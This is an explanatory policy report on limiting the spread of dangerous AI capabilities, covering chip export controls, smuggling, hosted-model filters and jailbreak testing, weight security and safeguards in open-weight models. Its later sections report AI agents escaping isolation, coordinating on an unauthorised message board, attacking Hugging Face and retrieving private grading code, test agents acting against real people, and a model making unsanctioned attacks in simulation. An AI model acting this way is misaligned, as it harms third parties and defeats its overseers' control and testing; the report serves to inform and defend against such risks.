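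Inspections could spread the capability. A Chinese inspector with full access to an unreleased American model might learn how it works or help to steal it, and an American inspector in China would pose the same risk. The two governments could reduce this danger by testing the model on a secure computer that both had checked and letting inspectors take away only the score, but they would still have to trust the computer.

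Checking for secret training is much harder. The compute available in a data centre is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the share of that speed used and the length of the run. A centre with 100,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second and used at 40% of full speed, would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 a day. It would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in three days and California's threshold of 10^26 in 29. An inspector who visited once a month could easily miss a run as large as the one behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the treaty would need continuous records from the chips or the power supply.

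A smaller centre takes longer but is easier to hide. With 2,000 of the same chips, a developer would need about five months to reach 10^25 FLOP and would use around three megawatts of electricity. Satellites can find the largest installations, but this one would be hard to tell from an ordinary data centre. Location checks built into chips could help inspectors find undeclared centres if both countries accepted the checks. As algorithms improve, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller centres.

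### Should there be a treaty on release?

Supporters of a treaty want binding limits before a disaster forces governments to act. According to the Bangladeshi news agency UNB, a group of specialists including senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked governments in 2025 to agree on "red lines" by the end of 2026, citing the treaties on nuclear tests and biological weapons. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that developers should have to prove a model is safe before selling it, as drug makers do. He suggested a framework convention that could adapt as AI advances, with UN oversight like that of the International Civil Aviation Organization, which coordinates standards among national regulators.

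This argument is especially strong for open releases because one country's decision affects all the others, and no later agreement can reverse it. A common limit would also remove a weakness in company policies such as DeepSeek's, under which each new open model makes a slightly weaker one look acceptable. Few companies can train a model near the frontier, so a treaty would at first need only a few governments to cooperate.

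The most serious practical objection to a convention is that it would be too slow. The Council of Europe opened its convention more than two years ago and is still waiting for ratifications, while open models match the capabilities of closed ones within months. A convention with general principles and a technical body that could update the tests would adapt faster, but countries would have to let that body restrict their companies without voting on each change.

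Many governments would also see a treaty restricting open-weight releases as unfair, because it would leave the best models with a few American companies and deprive poorer countries of software they can run themselves. Participants in the Barbados summit wanted wider access, including shared regional pools of chips to give more countries basic computing power. Under a trade like the nuclear bargain, countries that accepted limits on open weights could receive guaranteed access to hosted models, compute and help with testing. But the supplier can withdraw hosted access, and after Washington cut foreigners off from Fable 5 in June, many governments might not trust an American guarantee.

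A general limit on cyber capabilities seems unachievable for now, because it would cover much of what makes models useful for programming. A narrower agreement on biological weapons looks more feasible, because fewer people have a legitimate need for a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and an outbreak could harm both China and the United States regardless of whose model helped cause it. The proposed ban on some microbe-enhancing techniques in China's draft export list suggests that Beijing takes the danger seriously. The two governments could start by agreeing to test models for the ability to help novices make pathogens before any developer in either country publishes the weights, and to tell each other when a model fails.

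## How far do controls on chips and cloud computing slow the spread?

US controls on advanced chips have left Chinese developers with far less computing power than their American rivals, which slows their training and limits how many customers they can serve. But these developers publish open-weight models that are only a few months behind the frontier. A single training run needs only a small share of the chips that Chinese companies own, smuggle in or rent. Until November 2026, American export rules generally let them rent chips abroad that they could not import.

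### Why governments control chips

Governments can count and withhold chips more easily than model weights, partly because so few companies can make the chips. The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the best of these. The US "foreign direct product" rules extend US export controls to chips made abroad with American technology or software.

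Chips are harder to track after the first sale. A server with eight of them costs hundreds of thousands of dollars but fits on a pallet, and the manufacturer does not normally know where it ends up.

### What counts as a controlled chip

The main measure in the US rules is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number processed

Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It does twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same result. A data-centre chip generally needs an export licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The threshold falls to 1,600 for chips with high performance per unit of area, since a buyer could otherwise get round the rule by wiring many small chips together.

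Chip designers can also use a precise threshold to work out what they can still sell. The first rules, from October 2022, applied only to chips that exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The Commerce Department extended the rules to the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which is slow at training but has fast memory that suits it to running finished models. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

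| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB per second) | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Allowed again since July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to try to control where advanced chips went worldwide. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the rule's three tiers of countries. Close allies such as Britain and Japan could buy freely. Most other countries could expect approval up to a limit, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect refusal.

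The limit for a country in the middle tier was 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) over 2025–27, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The government of such a country could get up to twice as much by giving security assurances, and each buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. American cloud companies with a general authorisation to build data centres abroad had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

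The rule also created the export control on closed model weights trained with 10^26 FLOP or more. A company could send such weights to companies from allied countries without a licence if it met security requirements, but licence applications for most other buyers faced a presumption of denial. The control also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad on American chips.

Industry and several friendly governments protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce's export control bureau, BIS, announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this left companies unsure which parts still applied. BIS removed most of it on 19 November 2026, including the entry for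 model weights. To stop an American company from selling a closed frontier model's weights to a foreign buyer, officials would now have to rely on a more general power, as they did in their June letter to Anthropic.

### The decision to sell H200s to China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the sales. BIS put the decision into effect the following month. Its rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speeds below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The change covers the H200 but not Blackwell chips.

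An exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait longer because of the sale, and that total shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. The rule is stricter about chips outside China. A Chinese company that wants H200s for its data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, probably because officials find it hard to see who uses chips in third countries.

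The US government treats these chip sales as a security risk in its own rules. The 25% charge, which Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) describes as a tariff, gives the government a financial interest in the sales without making the chips safer.

The effect on China's computing power was small at first. In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). That may have changed since. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

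Congress may stop the administration from going further. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to attach this and two other chip export bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the ban has a good chance of becoming law.

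### Renting what a buyer cannot import

For years, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent time on the same chip abroad. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), under BIS's old opinions on cloud computing, US export controls did not stop data centres from serving customers in countries to which exporting the chips required a licence.

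In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing data for training an AI model. Their company had rented about 300 Nvidia servers there. The engineers could build the model in Malaysia and bring the finished weights home, so no controlled chip had to enter China.

In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. This requirement covered purchases by foreign subsidiaries but not rentals. The interim final rule of November 2026 also covers many rentals. BIS (2026) said the rule, which it credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing, was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips.

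The rule requires a licence to export or transfer chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Significant means more than 12 million TPP in total, at one data centre or across several linked ones. Data centres already above this level have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires a licence for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt from this requirement.

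Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s. Running at 40% of full speed, they would take about 13 months to do the 10^25 FLOP that triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk, or half as long with 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek has used. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to fine-tune a model or serve customers, but would struggle to train a model near the frontier in a single place. If each held eight H100s, the Malaysian servers in the *Journal*'s account probably had about three times the 12 million TPP threshold.

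The rule leaves several gaps. A company could rent just under 12 million TPP from each of several unconnected data centres, which would be awkward for one large training run but work well for experiments or serving customers. A front company with hidden owners could rent more than that, because the exporter needs a licence only if it knows, or has reason to know, who the customer is. The rule also governs exports and transfers of chips, so it is doubtful whether it covers chips that have never left the United States.

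The Remote Access Security Act would address this last problem by giving the Commerce Department power over remote access. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl, but it has not become law. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures against the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

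### Identity checks by cloud providers

Unlike banks, cloud providers in the United States have no general duty to find out who their customers are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models with dangerous potential. The Biden administration left office without finalising the rule.

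Identity checks have since come mostly as conditions on chip exports. A Chinese buyer of H200s must screen its own customers, and under the November rule data centres are expected to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a weaker proposal from June, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Because reporting would be voluntary, the bill would do little about a provider that profits from not checking its customers.

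Mandatory checks would help most against large training runs, which need thousands of chips for weeks and are easy to spot from the bill. They would help much less against a criminal who rents ten chips for an afternoon to run someone else's published model. A determined buyer can also find someone else to sign up, as the resellers who supplied fraudulent Claude accounts have shown.

### Smuggling

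The size of the smuggling trade is very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In a case the Justice Department announced in December 2025, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty after exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said people involved in the scheme replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

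In a much larger case, American officials are still examining whether Megaspeed, a data-centre company that reportedly bought chips from Nvidia in deals worth $12 billion, passed some of them on to China. Policymakers also suspect a Megaspeed executive of working for the Chinese government (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). House Democrats want records that would show whether the Commerce Department mishandled the investigation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026).

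In February 2026, BIS imposed a $252 million penalty on the equipment maker Applied Materials for sending chip-making machinery abroad without a licence, the second highest in the bureau's history, according to Miller & Chevalier. Such a penalty is a stronger threat to a company with assets in the United States than to a reseller who can close one company and register another, which is why BIS needs investigators abroad. Congress gave the bureau $44 million more for enforcement in the 2026 financial year, and BIS has asked for another $215 million for 2027, enough to more than double its enforcement team.

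### Chips that report where they are

A chip could help prove its own location by answering a signal from a computer at a known place. The computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the computer measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

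If a chip sold to a Malaysian company answers a computer in Singapore within six milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip look further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. To produce a fast reply, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key or keep the chip near Singapore. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be congested. A missing reply is also ambiguous, since some honest customers keep their computers offline.

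The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as location signals, facility inspections and statements from the companies. In November the Act was one of three chip bills Congress was considering for the defence bill, so it is probably among those that Scott approved.

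In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a member of Congress who cosponsors the act, has since said that Nvidia representatives acknowledged to him in private that the company could meet them. He has no written record of this and wants the bill to pass, and Nvidia did not comment. But the method needs only a stored key, a signature and a clock, all ordinary technology, so the harder problems are probably keeping the key secret and dealing with false alarms.

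Another objection is that buyers will not trust a chip that reports to its maker. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia responded that its chips had no "backdoors" or "kill switches". A location check needs neither, because the chip only has to answer a signal, but some customers may not believe that it does nothing else.

Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the House committee's text lets Commerce choose among the methods and refers to "periodic" inspections. A data centre owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips out or bring them back. The text also gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement, which would cover only chips exported after that date, so chips already in China would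 be unaffected.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

The clearest evidence that the controls have an effect is the roughly sevenfold American lead in AI compute since 2022. Lower investment in China explains some of this, but its largest technology companies could afford many more Nvidia chips than they have been able to buy.

Chinese developers say the chip shortage affects them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. When DeepSeek published its V3.2 model in late 2025, it acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had used less compute for training. Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI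 could devote huge amounts to research. Developers may exaggerate the shortage to attract money or to argue against the controls, but DeepSeek's admission of a weakness in its own model is harder to explain that way.

Chinese chips have not filled the gap. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about four-fifths of the H100's nominal processing power, but Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the total computing power of Huawei's output for the year would be about 5% of Nvidia's, and he expected the share to fall in 2026. Software is also a problem. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, with help from Huawei engineers, but had gone back to Nvidia's for training.

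Even so, the best Chinese open-weight models are only about three to seven months behind. That is less surprising given how few chips one training run needs. Running at 40% of full speed, 10,000 H100s could pre-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about four weeks. By the middle estimate, smugglers brought 14 times that many chips into China in one year. The controls would have to block almost all access to chips to stop a single run. They can do more to limit how many experiments a company runs beforehand and how many customers it can serve afterwards.

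Nobody knows how far behind Chinese developers would be without the controls, so critics can cite the short lag as evidence of failure, while supporters can argue that there would otherwise be no lag. The effect may also take years to appear. DeepSeek released V3 more than a year after Commerce banned the H800s used to train it, and the disadvantage of working with old chips grows with each new generation that American companies can buy.

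### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to about half. On this argument, Chinese buyers who cannot get Nvidia's chips order from Huawei instead, which funds Huawei's research and gives programmers a reason to write software for its chips. China could end up with a chip industry that the US government cannot control. Nvidia has billions of dollars at stake, but that does not make the argument wrong.

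Supporters of the controls usually reply that China was pursuing self-reliance anyway. The government set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls, and in 2025 officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 even though Washington allowed it. Huawei also cannot make enough chips to meet demand, so for now an H200 sold to China adds to the country's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. Huawei's main constraint is the difficulty of getting advanced manufacturing equipment and high-speed memory, which the United States and its allies also control.

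The reply is convincing for the next few years. Introl, which works on data centres and has no obvious reason to defend the controls, also concludes that the gap in computing power between the United States and China has widened. The argument about self-reliance gets stronger over a decade. If Chinese companies learn to make competitive chips in large numbers, they can sell them to anyone, and American rules on location signals and remote access will not apply to those chips.

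### Which routes the controls affect

Chip controls are most effective against independent training, where they can delay a developer that needs a large cluster. This effect weakens as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Distillation is harder to slow because the student model may need only a modest amount of further training.

Chip and cloud controls do very little to stop attackers from running published or stolen weights. Ten H200s, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, are enough to load Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights, and an attacker can rent that many. A shortage of chips does limit how many copies an attacker can run at once. That would matter to a government that wanted thousands of AI agents to search for software flaws day and night, but not to a gang with a few targets.

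The controls may have a harmful side effect, because a shortage of chips encourages Chinese companies to publish their models' weights instead of relying on hosted access. Selling China more chips would weaken that incentive, but it would also help Chinese developers train stronger models, which they would still have other commercial reasons to publish.

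## Can a company keep a dangerous capability behind its own service?

A company that offers a model only as a hosted service can keep most customers from using the model's dangerous abilities, at least for some months. Testers have spent thousands of hours attacking the filters on Anthropic's Fable models without finding a way to unlock everything the filters block. But filters work only on people who use the service, so they would not hinder a thief who copied the weights. A dangerous model can also do harm before it has any customers. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

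### The layers of protection

A developer can train a hosted model to refuse dangerous requests, such as writing an exploit for a web browser, but unusual wording can sometimes get past a trained refusal. Separate classifiers therefore check both the request and the answer as the model writes it. If a classifier on Fable 5 detects a forbidden task, the system tells the user and passes the request to a weaker Anthropic model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation among the subjects that can trigger this switch. Anthropic says this affects under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

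The company can also check who is signing up, search past conversations for patterns of misuse that no single request would reveal, and ban the people responsible. Sign-up checks are probably the weakest layer of defence, since resellers opened thousands of fraudulent Claude accounts for companies that wanted to distil the models.

Monitoring also conflicts with privacy, because a company can search past conversations only if somebody has stored them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a compromise in which business customers will store the data on their own cloud systems and, by default, do any human review themselves. This could work well against a rogue employee or an intruder, but less well if the customer itself is the danger. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic keeping their data, which presumably leaves the company less to search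 afterwards.

### How well the filters work

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested several filter designs against people trying to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's earlier design (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Anthropic trained both on examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. Some attacks succeeded because neither classifier saw the whole exchange, so the newer designs check each answer together with the request.

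Running a second language model on every exchange is expensive. The final design therefore starts with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no cost. Only the exchanges it finds suspicious, about 5.5% of the total, go to a separate classifier built from a small Claude model. The system then combines the two results:

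final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the final score is too high, the system blocks the answer.

Testers tried to find a single technique that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted a technique as a serious bypass if it got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Serious bypasses | Attempts | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
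|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 |
| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 |
| A cheap filter, then a better one | 5 | 569,000 | About 28 |
| A probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | About 4 |

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final design. The only serious bypass took 30 hours to find and failed on at least one of the eight questions. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. The version published in 2025 had refused 0.38%. However, Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own implementation of the older design, so the latest changes explain only a small part of the improvement.

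These are good results, but testers found too few bypasses to measure the gain in security precisely. At the older design's rate, they would have found about four serious bypasses in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be partly luck. Experts outside the main testing programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, using automated tools and a lot of effort. All the researchers worked at Anthropic, and the test did not cover hacking.

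An attacker who gets past the filters may also end up with a less capable model. Two techniques that evaded the older filters cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. This difference worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a technique that does less damage to the model's abilities.

### The cost to honest users

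An average refusal rate doesn't show how much refusals vary between users, since a virologist asks about viruses all day and most people never do. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. Anthropic chose this over delaying the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. An update in August cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, which mostly helped patients, students and doctors. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional research in biology.

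In cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers make similar requests, Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that only slightly succeeds unlocks only harmless work. In September it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking. Even so, its filters now interrupt programmers about 60% less often per session, because they have become more precise and because anyone may use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. Three months earlier, the Commerce Department had restricted Fable 5 because a technique got it to do much the same thing. Requests to write exploits still go to a weaker model.

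Outside testers have mostly supported Anthropic's confidence in its filters. The US government, the UK's AISI and several private organisations took part in testing before Fable 5's launch, and Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Two outside organisations and the security firm Gray Swan tested the filters on Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. But Anthropic itself published these findings, and the industry has no agreed definition of a critical jailbreak.

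Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale that would score jailbreaks on four criteria: how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they take to use and how easily others could find them. A shared scale might have shortened the dispute in June. By Anthropic's evidence, the technique in Amazon's report would have scored very low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work.

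### Who gets the stronger version

With vetted access, a company avoids some of the difficulty of judging requests because it checks the customer instead. Anthropic began this way with Project Glasswing and Mythos Preview. Nine weeks later, it split its next model into Fable 5, a filtered version for the public, and Mythos 5, a version for approved users.

The newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, is also one model with two sets of safeguards. Organisations can apply for Mythos through one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Approved organisations may still face some restrictions. When Anthropic introduced the life sciences programme, it loosened the rules on professional biology for members but kept all the other safeguards.

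OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. Each company chose its own partners at first, though Constantin relayed a disputed report that the government must now approve the partners.

Many organisations wanted Mythos and could not get it, according to CyberScoop. In September, only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic was working with the government to admit more partners, including foreign ones. A hospital in another country may run the same software as an approved American company, with the same flaws, but have to wait for someone else to find and fix them. Price is also a barrier, and Forrester expects that, together with the need for approval, it will widen the gap between well-protected and poorly protected organisations.

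A company can narrow that gap by giving defenders the results of the model's work without access to the model. Anthropic's Claude Security, which is available to all of the company's enterprise customers, uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs for a person to review. This is safer than open access, but a list of flaws also helps an attacker, so its safety depends heavily on checking that customers submit only code they are responsible for.

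Splitting the model into two versions gives no protection if someone steals the weights. Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so a thief would have the model without its classifiers and could fine-tune away its trained refusals.

### Protecting the weights from theft

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, defines five levels of security by the attackers a developer should be able to stop at each level.

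| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A developer can make theft harder by reducing the number of people and machines with access, requiring two people to approve sensitive actions, and keeping the weights encrypted even while the model runs. It can also limit how much data leaves its servers. Kimi K3's weights, for example, take up about 1.4 terabytes. If a thief could send out only 10 gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm, copying a model of that size would take 140 days. The service can keep running normally under such a limit because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights.

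RAND's researchers concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. There is little public evidence of how secure the companies actually are. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, it aimed them mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not promise to stop the most sophisticated state operations. Google's framework that year recommended roughly level 2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to plan for outside criminals and insiders, which is close to level 3.

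Both companies have probably improved their security since, but outsiders must rely mostly on the companies' own descriptions. Companies have good reason not to publish the details, which would also help attackers. An independent inspector could confirm a company's security level without revealing its methods.

The threat now comes from AI models as well as people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures that block harmful actions by the company's own models. OpenAI has disclosed that on 19 July five of its agents managed to run commands on its research computers and retrieve private code used for grading tests. The agents are not known to have taken any weights, but the incident suggests that developers should treat their own models as possible insider threats.

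### Company promises and who can change them

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a document in which they name dangerous levels of capability and promise particular safeguards for models that reach them. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and kept the biology filters from Fable 5 on the public version.

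These judgements leave the company a lot of discretion. The system card for Mythos 5.2 describes an exercise in which teams used the model to plan difficult biological work. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for plans made with the weaker Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, but complained that Anthropic did not say what result would have led it to the opposite conclusion. He disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about a separate threshold for automating AI research, citing an estimate that AI was already making research at the company about 1.9 times as fast.

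A company can also change the thresholds. Between its previous risk report and August 2026, Anthropic revised its definitions for both new weapons and automated research. Its board approves such changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, and no outsider has a veto. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. DeepSeek's policy also depends on what others have released. California's law makes large developers justify such changes in public, but it still relies on companies to design their own safety practices, as Singer and colleagues explain in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*.

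In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a unilateral commitment, made in earlier versions of its policy, to pause the training of stronger models if it could not make them safe enough in time. This was the most disputed change to the policy. The new version separated the measures Anthropic would take by itself from stricter ones it recommended for the whole industry, and promised regular public reports on risk.

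Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Some security measures were also beyond any one company, as RAND's conclusion about level 5 suggests. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview that spring, within weeks of its announcement, which gave the argument about competition some support.

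Critics answer that a promise to pause is needed most when competitors are close, because that is when a company loses the most by stopping. If the company withdraws the promise for that reason, it gives the public little protection. In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it. The organisers cited the February decision, and more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

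Anthropic's argument is also weaker when the company is in the lead. Competitors learn from the leading models, partly through distillation, so a pause by the leader would probably slow them somewhat. But it would not stop them, and the leader would bear most of the burden. A binding rule for all developers would address this problem better than one company's promise, and Anthropic says it wants such rules.

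### Harm before release

Companies mostly design their safeguards on the assumption that danger begins when a model reaches its users. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be looking mainly for information about how OpenAI scored the test. No customer had asked for the attack, so account checks and bans could not have prevented it.

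Expert testers have had the same problem. In August, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the agents were built on Anthropic and OpenAI models. AISI had given them internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. It paused its most dangerous tests and resumed most of its work around the end of September. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how AISI designs its tests.

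Simulation is a safer way to study this behaviour. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it with other language models simulating the outside world, so none of its actions had real effects. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The testers had switched off its cyber classifiers to see what it would attempt without them, so the result does not measure how often the public version would behave this way. It does show why a test environment must be secure enough to contain a model without its usual filters.

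## Can safeguards survive in a model that anyone can download?

Safeguards have not reliably survived in downloadable models so far. Someone who runs a model's weights can leave out the developer's filters, and can usually undo the model's trained refusals with a little further training. The most durable method researchers have tested is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. When applied to biology, this method withstood a lot of tampering in small models. Moonshot tried something similar for hacking, but Kimi K3.1 Pro could still exploit about four in five of the flaws in the company's own test.

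### What users can remove

The classifiers that guard a hosted model are separate programs that run on the developer's computers. A developer can publish such filters alongside the weights, as Alibaba and IBM have done, and they help businesses that want to prevent harmful outputs from their chatbots. But a user who doesn't want a filter can choose not to run it. The developer also can't check accounts, monitor misuse or ban users, because running a downloaded model doesn't require an account.

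Developers also lose the chance to repair a mistake once people have downloaded a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey of 16 unsolved problems, gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. After outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the old one. It could not have done this with its open-weight gpt-oss models.

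Trained refusals come with the weights, but refusal training mostly changes how a model responds and leaves its knowledge in place. Fine-tuning can reverse that change. According to the survey, attackers have consistently undone the best safety training within dozens of steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for another purpose, and standard tests often failed to detect this.

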